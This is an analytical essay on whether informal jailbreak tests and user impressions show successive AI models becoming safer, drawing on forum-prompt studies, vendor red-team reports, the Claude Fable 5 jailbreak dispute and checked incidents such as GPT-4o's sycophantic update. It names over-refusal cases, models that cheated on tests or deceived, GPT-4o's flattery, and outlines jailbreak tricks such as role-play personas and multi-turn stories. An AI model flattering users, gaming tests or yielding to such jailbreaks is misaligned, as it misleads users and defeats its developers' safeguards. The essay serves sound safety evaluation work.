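# Forecasting AI safety progress from informal user tests of successive model versions

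## The claim that each AI model version is safer than the last

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell access to large language models and replace them with new versions every few months. They train the models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some users have tried to get round that training for fun, and they test each new release. Many report that it is harder to break than the one before, and some predict from this trend that later models will be safer still.

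Most of this evidence comes from informal testing, in which someone tries a model without a fixed protocol, sample or scoring rule and reports an impression or a few transcripts. Such tests have some value, but they are weak support for a forecast about models that do not exist yet.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and safeguards

Suppose a newspaper puts a chatbot on its puzzle page and trains it not to give away the day's crossword answers. A reader asks for the answer to 7 across, and the bot declines, which is called a refusal. The reader then asks for a short story in which a grandmother solves the same crossword aloud, and the bot writes it, including the answers. The reworded request is a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold.

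Safeguards are everything that blocks harmful use, both the refusal training inside the model and the filters, monitors and account bans around it. If the newspaper had run a filter that detected the day's answers in the story and blocked it, the safeguards would have held even though the model complied. If the grandmother trick had worked for any clue on any day, it would have been a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it much more significant than a single lucky success.

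Robustness is how well safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail so that its developer learns where it is weak. Capability is how well a model performs difficult tasks, usually measured by benchmark scores. Higher capability does not by definition mean greater robustness.

### The inference and its assumptions

Written out in full, the reasoning behind the forecast has four steps:

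1. A user's attempts fail more often on the new version than they did on the old one.
2. The new version is therefore more robust.
3. Robustness is therefore on a rising trend.
4. The next version will therefore be more robust again.

Saying that one version fails more often than another compares two rates, so the user must have made similar attempts on both versions, in similar numbers, and counted failures by the same rule. Some replies may also come from a different model than the one being tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the filters on Claude Fable 5 block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

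Failed jailbreak attempts are evidence of greater robustness only if they resemble what a determined attacker would do. Often they just repeat the tricks that worked last time, and developers train against those. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes using data from earlier models' use to reduce the number of jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4. Old tricks would therefore be expected to fail whether or not new ones have become harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took them over seven hours and a new method, though they did break it, as they have every system they tested. A hobbyist who tried only the public attack might well have concluded that the later system was unbreakable, and could not have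 measured how much harder it had become to break.

Establishing a trend requires the same measurement on more than two versions, because two versions give only one difference. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemma models succeeded more often on the third generation than on the second, and least often on the fourth. Someone who started testing at the third generation would have seen steady progress and missed the earlier increase in successful attacks.

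The forecast assumes that whatever produced past gains will continue to produce them, so the cause of those gains matters. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's red teaming, recalled an early hope that models would get smart enough to "understand the situation" and stop giving harmful help. If that were the cause, models would become more robust as they became more capable. Davies credits the gains mainly to companies' targeted spending on filters and additional training. If he is right, forecasting robustness requires forecasting how much companies will spend and on which kinds of misuse. The forecast also has to account for attackers, who in his team's experience have found better methods each time defenders made progress.

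### Who makes the claim

The press has made nearly this claim. In March 2025 Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025) concluded that "Tricking large language models continues to get more difficult", based on an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by the company Holistic AI. GPT-4.5 resisted 36 of the auditors' 37 jailbreak prompts (97.3%), while OpenAI's older o1 resisted all 37. Grok-3, which xAI released within two weeks of GPT-4.5, resisted only one, so release date explains little of the difference between models. In GPT-4.5's one failure, the testers told it to play an unrestricted AI named Sydney, and it replied in character with a friendly greeting. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends entirely on the scoring rule. The audit did find GPT-4.5 better than o1 at declining plainly harmful requests, and a narrower conclusion about those requests would have been better supported.

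Developers also describe a trend. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, says of the model, "It continues our trend towards safer and more secure models". The evidence it gives is about the model's own behavior and its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

Researchers at the companies have made a related claim about alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more aligned than the Claude 4 models of four months earlier, and that Opus 4.5 was more aligned still. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result, and he said this agreed with "anecdotal evidence, and user impressions". He also recalled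 being worried by several heavily trained models of late 2024 and early 2025 that cheated on tests or deceived, so the improvement he describes followed a bad period. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned". He added that the improvement falls short of the rising stakes, and listed robustness against attackers among the problems not yet fully solved.

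Neither of them claimed that jailbreaks are disappearing. A skilled attacker can still jailbreak a model that is honest and well behaved with ordinary users, so "more aligned" does not mean "harder to break."

### Three quantities under one word

Even leaving alignment aside, "safer" can mean that a model refuses plainly worded harmful requests more often, that its safeguards are harder to defeat, or that less harm follows when they fail.

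Refusal of plain requests is the easiest to measure, since it takes only a list of harmful questions and a count, but the score is also easy to inflate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones in its safety index, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a mild example of excessive refusal. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes because cigarettes are harmful, while a later version suggested duty-free shops. A count of refusals alone would have recorded that improvement as a decline in safety.

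Comparing refusals across versions became harder in August 2025, when OpenAI changed what it trains its models to do. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July party or an explosion. OpenAI had trained earlier models to either refuse or comply. Starting with GPT-5, it trains them to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. A tally of refusals before and after that change compares two policies and is little help in judging which model gives away more dangerous information.

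"Robustness" properly means the effort needed to defeat safeguards. Testers can measure it in expert hours, as the UK institute does, or in dollars, as the research organisation FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Most informal reports give neither figure, and record that an attempt failed without saying how long the tester kept trying.

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, the harm depends partly on whether its answer is useful, since the answer may be vague or wrong. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful success by a factor of two to three when attacks were run on the model they were developed against, and by a factor of six to sixteen when they were carried over to another generation. Harm also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft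 scale for grading jailbreaks gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a hypothetical model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, that jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak with the same result scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A new model can improve on one measure of safety without improving on another. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, OpenAI found GPT-5 safer than its o3 model when given direct malicious prompts, but about as safe as o3 and GPT-4o on a benchmark of jailbreaks. Different testers can also reach different results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and Tom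 Quinn reported that it judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. This does not strictly contradict the improvement OpenAI found, because OpenAI used different prompts and compared GPT-5 with o3, but the two results suggest opposite trends to anyone who has seen only one of them.

Attacks can also succeed more often without a model becoming the most harmful, or succeed less often while doing more harm overall. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covered eight model releases, the share of successful attacks on Claude models rose by 10% from the older releases to the newer, yet Claude still had the lowest expected harmfulness of the four model families. The second case is more worrying. If a new version halves the share of attacks that succeed, but each success does three times as much harm, the expected harm from a given number of attacks rises by half.

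Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, illustrates how a new model can have stronger safeguards without posing less risk. As a margin of safety, Anthropic set its filters to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that outside groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours red teaming the model without finding a universal jailbreak. But Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's filters, though it led only to flaws that older models could also find. The statement describes the safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and the resulting risk as "comparable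 to the risks of existing models". By Anthropic's own assessment, then, the much stronger safeguards kept the overall risk about the same.

### What "82% less likely" measured

The best-known early claim of this kind was about GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our most capable and aligned model yet" in a post quoted in OnMSFT's *OpenAI head Sam Altman announces ChatGPT-4* (2023). OpenAI said on its product page that "on our internal evaluations" GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

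The system card explains that OpenAI staff built the internal content tests by writing or gathering prompts meant to draw out particular kinds of banned content, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. They ran the prompts through a model and used classifiers and human reviewers to decide whether the output contained such content. They chose areas that they considered high-risk and areas that they were training the model to handle better. The tests therefore focused on the areas where OpenAI had done the most work, which makes them reasonable for checking whether the training worked but less useful for estimating how the model would do in other areas.

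The 82% is also a relative figure. A fall from 50 bad answers in 100 to 9 is a reduction of 82%, and so is a fall from 50 in 10,000 to 9. The figure alone does not show how often GPT-4 still went wrong. It also concerns requests for banned content, with no attacker adapting to the model's replies. A few lines below the figure, OpenAI's technical report states that jailbreaks still existed and that the company would need to monitor for abuse. The system card notes that GPT-4 without its safety measures could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities.

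The claim is informative about how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared on OpenAI's own list of forbidden requests. It does not show how much longer a determined person would have needed to break GPT-4 than GPT-3.5, which a forecast of robustness would have to start from. Whether the evidence is a hobbyist's post, an archive of conversations, a benchmark table or a red team's timesheet, it has to measure the same thing in the same way on both versions.

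## How hobbyists and everyday users test new models

Most people who form an opinion about a model's safety do so through ordinary use rather than deliberate testing. They ask for help with a crime novel or a question about medication, the model declines, and they remember it. When a new version comes out, they notice whether it declines more or less often than the old one did. Few of them try to get around a refusal, so they learn how strict the model is with ordinary requests, which is a poor guide to how well it resists deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

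Other users compare models on purpose. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own prompts and judging the answers by feel. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

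Users' impressions of a new model depend heavily on the prompts they choose. Itzhak and colleagues took 100 coding problems and invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. AI judges picked the better answer from each user's point of view, with a correct answer always beating a wrong one. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o on only 9% of the problems in their original wording. It won on 94% when the problems were reworded to suit a beginner, but on only 8% when the rewording was neutral. The experiment tested coding, not safety, and a small check of the AI judges against people was inconclusive for the reworded problems. Still, if rewording prompts can change which model seems better at coding, there is little reason to expect impressions of safety to be more stable.

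### People who try to break models

Deliberate attackers share prompts on Reddit, Discord and websites that collect them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most prolific posted 36 over about eight months.

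Some individuals have a large following. The best known goes by the name "Pliny the Liberator" and publishes jailbreaks of new models soon after release. In June 2026 Pliny posted one for Claude Fable 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the model's restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic disputed the jailbreak, and neither side offered much evidence that others could reproduce. (The US government directive that led Anthropic to suspend the model followed a different report, by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic.)

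Other testers put the same private set of questions to each new model. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training against them, but it also stops readers from checking the results. *A Theory-Grounded Red-Teaming Benchmark (GPT-5 vs Claude Opus 4.1)* (Jay, 2025) describes testing the two models with 100 prompts and scoring each answer from 1 to 3 on four dimensions. The post gives a few examples but not the aggregate figures, which Jay offers for licensing. In one example, a user asks GPT-5 why polite requests fail when trick questions sometimes work, and GPT-5 gives a hedged reply. Jay counts this as a failure because the model did not reaffirm its limits, but most other testers would not count it as a jailbreak.

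Finally, companies that sell security products for AI systems have staff and software for running attacks, so they can test a model within hours of its release, when press interest is highest.

### How the hobbyists work

The fullest account of how such people work is an early study, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023). Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The group included researchers, a game designer, staff at Microsoft and Google, and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm.

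Most attacked models out of curiosity and for fun, though some also worried about the harm that models might do. Several mentioned the social credit they got from entertaining posts. One had reached 100,000 people with a ChatGPT rewrite of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Hobbyists often just wanted the model to do what they asked, while professionals wanted to find ways it could fail. Most non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They had no fixed rule for when to stop, and kept going until the output was good enough for their purpose.

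Most of the interviewees kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many said they should. One described their system as "notes and notes and notes". This is a serious problem for comparing versions. Suppose a hobbyist breaks one model after six tries and gives up on its successor after six. The successor may be more robust, or the hobbyist may have been lucky the first time. Estimating the two success rates would require a log of every attempt on both models.

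### What happened to the forum prompts

Shen and colleagues ran the same attacks on several models, which hobbyists rarely do. They took 55 jailbreak prompts from the eleven largest families in their collection and combined each with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policies restricted. They asked every question five times. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered the question rather than refusing or evading it.

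The March 2023 results give context for OpenAI's 82% figure for GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 1.3% of plain questions about illegal activity, compared with 5.3% for GPT-3.5. With the forum prompts attached, GPT-4 answered 54.4% and GPT-3.5 answered 51.7%. Across all 13 topics, the jailbreaks had an average success rate of 68.5% on both models. Both models usually discussed some of those topics, such as political lobbying and financial advice, without a jailbreak, so the average overstates how much dangerous help the prompts obtained. But it gives no sign that the forum prompts worked less well on the newer model.

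The researchers also tested two later point releases of GPT-3.5:

| GPT-3.5 release | Plain questions answered | Average success with forum jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% |

A hobbyist who pasted the same prompts into each release would have seen almost no change and then a large improvement, apparently because OpenAI had learned to recognise the prompts. When the researchers attached the old jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, the November release refused those too. Small automatic changes to about one word in twenty raised the jailbreaks' average success rate to 38.8%, roughly halfway back to its old level. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's success rate.

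These models are long out of date, and the percentages don't apply to current ones. The mechanism still matters, because prompts that people share publicly are the easiest for developers to block.

### What gets lost between a test and a public report

**Users tend to post only their successful attempts to make a model misbehave.** Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 attempts, and each attempt has a 10% chance of working. About 880 of them will succeed at least once. If the next version cuts the chance to 0.1%, only about 20 will. The success rate has fallen a hundredfold, but 20 screenshots are still enough to fill a forum's front page. Selective posting therefore makes progress look smaller than it is. Regenerating replies adds to the problem, because a screenshot of a bad reply doesn't show whether the model fails once in 100 tries or every time.

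**Developers patch known prompts.** This makes progress look larger, as the GPT-3.5 results illustrate, and it also affects more careful counts. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) reports that, from a catalogue of known attacks run on three Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Using one catalogue for all three releases makes this much better evidence than a few screenshots, and 0DIN reasonably calls the drop real progress. But Anthropic had the best chance to train against known attacks. The Fable 5 test also ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum.

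**Testers get better.** Several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed relied on intuition built up through experience. If a tester who needed an hour to break last year's model also needs an hour for this year's, the model may have improved as fast as the tester did. Regular testers' growing skill therefore makes progress look smaller. Newcomers can make it look larger if they try last year's prompts on this year's model and conclude that it is secure. Most accounts in the forum data posted only one jailbreak, so the mix of novices and experts could easily change between releases.

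Attackers tend to target the models that most people use. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, Shen and colleagues found that 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% were for GPT-4. Much of that gap may have come from how few people were attacking GPT-4, so counting published jailbreaks could make it look much safer than it was. Such counts exaggerate progress when a new version is expensive or little used at first.

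**Some skilled attackers withhold their methods.** Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts on public sites, to keep developers from detecting them. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. If the best attacks stay private, people who test with public ones will overestimate how robust a new model is, and therefore overestimate progress.

An attacker can also announce a method while keeping it secret, as Pliny did in July 2026 when claiming to have one that works on all models. If the claim is true, no developer has made much progress on at least one important measure. But outsiders can't check whether it is true or what "works" means, so for now it should hardly change anyone's forecast. A method that gets every model to swear is far less important than one that gets every model to help with a weapon. Daily Security Review points out that such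 claims have no established disclosure process comparable to CVE tracking, which security researchers use to register software flaws. With such a process, Pliny could in principle show the method to a trusted third party without releasing it to everyone.

Companies ban accounts, which removes some of the most persistent attackers, and the people who remain are more likely to give up early. This makes progress look larger. Part of the effect is real, because bans are a safeguard and having to open new accounts slows attackers down. But successful attacks could drop after a wave of bans even if the model itself were no harder to break.

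A company that sells protection for AI models benefits when customers believe the models are unsafe without it. That incentive usually makes progress look smaller. The company's findings can still be accurate, and 0DIN, for example, reported large improvements while promoting its own scanner. Developers have the opposite incentive, so their launch announcements call for the same caution.

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so forecasters cannot correct for them and recover the true trend. The effects also extend beyond hobbyists, because the attacks that people choose to post influence what professionals and academics test later. A professional red teamer told Inie and colleagues that their team had built its tools by doing "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Interviewees in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often took up the subject after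 seeing users share jailbreaks online, and one team collected forum discussions as data.

### "Broken on launch day"

People now routinely announce that someone has broken a new model within a day of its release. Such announcements were already common when Inie and colleagues did their interviews, and failures became public within hours whenever a major company released a new model.

Evidence helps to decide between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If attackers break every model on its first day, whether robustness is rising, falling or flat, those breaks are uninformative about the trend. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took ten minutes to break one system and over seven hours to break another, but public attackers would have broken both on launch day. A model that survived a month of determined public attack would be surprising, and would be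 evidence of a change in robustness.

Knowing how long a jailbreak took is of limited help in comparing models. According to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*, the security company NeuralTrust broke Grok-4 in two days and GPT-5 in 24 hours. These figures measure elapsed time, and the researchers may have worked for most of it or for only an hour, so GPT-5 was not necessarily half as robust. The researchers also had more practice by the time they tested GPT-5. The two models come from different companies, so even a perfect comparison would not show whether either company's models are improving.

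What the attackers got the model to produce also matters. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* reports that NeuralTrust used a story told over several turns to get GPT-5 to describe how to make a Molotov cocktail. That is a real failure, but weak evidence about subjects such as biological weapons, where developers apply stronger safeguards.

### The conflicting reports on GPT-5

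OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) recounts that Microsoft said its red team had rated the model among OpenAI's safest. OpenAI's system card described more than 9,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts. A day after the launch, the security company NeuralTrust announced that it had jailbroken GPT-5, and another, SPLX, said the model was easier to break than GPT-4o.

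SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) deserves more attention than a typical launch-day announcement because it compares two models on the same tests. It describes over 1,000 attack scenarios in three configurations: with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), with basic safety instructions, and with instructions strengthened by SPLX's product. Higher scores are better.

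| Configuration | GPT-4o overall | GPT-5 overall | GPT-4o security | GPT-5 security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 29 | 11 | 82 | 2 |
| Basic instructions | 81 | 57 | 52 | 43 |
| SPLX's instructions | 97 | 55 | 94 | 55 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the newer model every time, which directly challenges the idea that each version is safer than the last. The size of its lead is much less clear. On security, the category that includes jailbreaks, the gap was 80 points with no system prompt but only 9 with basic instructions. GPT-4o's security score also fell by 30 points when SPLX added safety instructions. This is the opposite of what one would expect and makes the scores hard to interpret.

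The overall score is even harder to interpret because it includes "business alignment", which covers things like whether the model promotes a competitor's products. Security Boulevard reported that GPT-5 without a system prompt "failed 89% of the time – allowing for a successful attack", compared with 71% for GPT-4o. Readers would naturally take these figures for attack success rates, but they are 100 minus the overall scores and include some failures unrelated to harmful help.

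The timing may also have favored GPT-4o. By August 2025 it had been public for over a year, which gave OpenAI time to fix weaknesses that outsiders found. CyberScoop reports that many of the flaws researchers found in GPT-5 were ones developers had already patched in older models. If so, launch-day tests compared a patched model with one that had not yet been patched. Such tests are a fair guide to which model was safer to use that week, but they probably understate how robust GPT-5 would become.

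SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, called GPT-5's performance "terrible" and said OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run tests that were "not industry relevant". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had tested GPT-5 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark. Neither statement explains why the results differed. Finding out would require running both sets of tests on the same configurations.

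The name "GPT-5" is ambiguous because it covers a quick model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The Jailbreak Index, an anonymous hobby website, lists attack success rates of 67% for GPT-4o, 78% for the quick GPT-5 model and 20% for the reasoning model. By these figures, GPT-5 was either slightly easier to break than GPT-4o or much harder, depending on the model. But the figures are doubtful. The site lists a success rate of 0.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, yet gives it a lower difficulty rating than GPT-4o. Its percentages also probably come from tests that are not comparable, because it draws on academic papers, system cards and vendors' reports.

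Meanwhile, many ordinary users came to think that GPT-5 was too strict. Tom's Guide's *What happened to ChatGPT-5?* quotes a widely shared post that complained of "ridiculous censorship, random routing, and template phrases". These complaints and the vendors' findings can both be right. The complaints came months after the launch, when OpenAI had already made further safety changes, so the two groups were using different versions of the service. They were also judging different behaviour, since the users noticed refusals of ordinary requests while the vendors tested resistance to attack.

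## Four cases in which informal reports were checked

Informal reports about a model usually go unchecked, but in four cases researchers or the developer investigated them and published their findings. The complaints about GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude between 2023 and 2025 were mostly about the quality or tone of answers, so checking them shows how well users notice that a model has changed. The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about jailbreaks.

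### GPT-4 in 2023

In May 2023, about two months after GPT-4 came out, users on Hacker News, Reddit and OpenAI's forum began to complain that the model had become lazier and less accurate. Some suspected that OpenAI had replaced it with a cheaper one without saying so. In July Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber. He suggested that heavy users were starting to notice faults they had missed before.

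A few days later Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They had put the same questions to the March and June releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These are their main results for GPT-4, including some from a later revision of the paper:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime (primes only) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
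| Correct on whether a number is prime (half primes, half not) | 84% | 51% |
| Code that worked exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that worked once formatting marks were removed | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered with a public jailbreak attached | 78% | 31% |

News outlets reported the fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They also tested composite numbers and concluded that both releases were mostly guessing, with the March release tending to guess "prime" and the June release "composite".

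Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their own test, and the drop in accuracy shrank to 33 points. That is still large, and guessing doesn't fully explain it, because a March release that always answered "prime" would have scored only 50% on the balanced set. In their revised paper, they attribute part of the drop to the June release being less likely to work step by step when told to.

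The June release had started to wrap its code in marks that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running if someone pastes it straight into a program. With the marks removed, the June release did better than the March one, reversing the original coding result.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do with the right prompt, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Developers keep training models after release, and this can easily change which prompts work. A user whose prompts stop working has lost something real and may well think the model has got dumber, even if a different prompt would get the old result.

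So the users were right that GPT-4 was changing, but the measurements don't show that it had become less capable, or that users had noticed the changes Chen and colleagues measured. The complaints began before the June release, and many came from people using the ChatGPT website, while the researchers tested the versions OpenAI offered to software developers.

The last two rows of the table concern robustness. GPT-4's June release, which users were calling worse, declined more sensitive questions than the March release and was much better at resisting a well-known role-play jailbreak. The same jailbreak worked on GPT-3.5 96% of the time in June, down from 100% in March. Shen and colleagues' forum prompts remained similarly effective on GPT-3.5 over those months. Results from one public prompt are weak evidence about other attacks, but anyone who judged GPT-4's safety that summer from users'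 general mood would have missed the improvement.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Over the next two days, users posted examples of extravagant flattery, such as ChatGPT praising a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick and congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. Sam Altman agreed publicly that the model had become too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of being honest or useful. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

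OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes what the company knew before it launched the update. Automated tests had generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

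This is probably the best evidence for informal testing. A few people who talked to the model before its public release noticed a problem that the formal tests had missed. The tests missed it because none of those OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

But the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing either, according to OpenAI, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Their warning that something was wrong gave the company little idea of what to look for or how bad it might be. Ordinary users were much more specific after the launch, because when hundreds of millions of people use a product, even an occasional absurd reply will reach someone who posts it.

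Users could not have known the cause. OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thought this had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably rewarded agreeable answers, because people often prefer them. The same preference may explain why the small user trial went well, since asking people which reply they like is a poor way to detect flattery.

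OpenAI confirmed the change that users had reported and withdrew the update. The size of the change is still unclear, because OpenAI's account did not include measured rates of sycophancy from before and after the update. When the company released GPT-5 that August, it published sycophancy scores of 14.5% for GPT-4o and 5.2% for GPT-5's quick model, but none for the withdrawn update.

### Claude in August and September 2025

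In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude had got worse, especially at programming. The complaints increased sharply at the end of the month. Many suspected that Anthropic was serving a weaker model to save money when demand was high.

Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* on 17 September. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and blamed three bugs in the systems that run its models:

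- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a faulty server setting sometimes caused models to pick words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a few Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, or obvious errors in code.
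- **A compiler fault.** Also from 25 August, new code exposed a hidden flaw in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. The flaw sometimes made a model overlook the most likely next word. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to other models.

The complaints were therefore correct about quality, but according to Anthropic, the most popular explanation was wrong. "The model got worse" was also wrong in a narrow sense, because the faults were in the systems that served the models. Outsiders can't inspect those systems, so they have to take the company's word for the denial. Still, the postmortem is detailed and embarrassing enough to be fairly credible.

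The problem affected some users much more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. One programmer could have had a terrible week while a colleague saw nothing unusual, so conflicting reports could both have been accurate.

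Anthropic was slow to work this out even though it had the complaints and far more data than any user. It says it couldn't distinguish the early August reports from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Three overlapping bugs caused different symptoms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change it had made that day.

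That jump is the most useful detail in the postmortem for judging informal reports. Complaints rose on the day the problem got worse, even though Anthropic's evaluations had found nothing. Individual complaints about Claude were nearly useless for diagnosing the problem, but the number of complaints over time was a good indication of when something had happened.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with separate filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks or with most work in biology and chemistry. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that one outside partner had sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 had complied with none. Anthropic also said that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing,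 and that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely.

Within 48 hours of the launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots with material on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt. Pliny said the method used several AI agents together.

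Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which is possible with nearly every language model, but that the filters against the most dangerous uses would still have been working. Anthropic later wrote that it publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to keep Claude from revealing them.

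Anthropic's explanation is plausible because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and a screenshot might well show the older model's answer. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

**Amazon's report.** The report behind the suspension came from professional researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon told Anthropic about a bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

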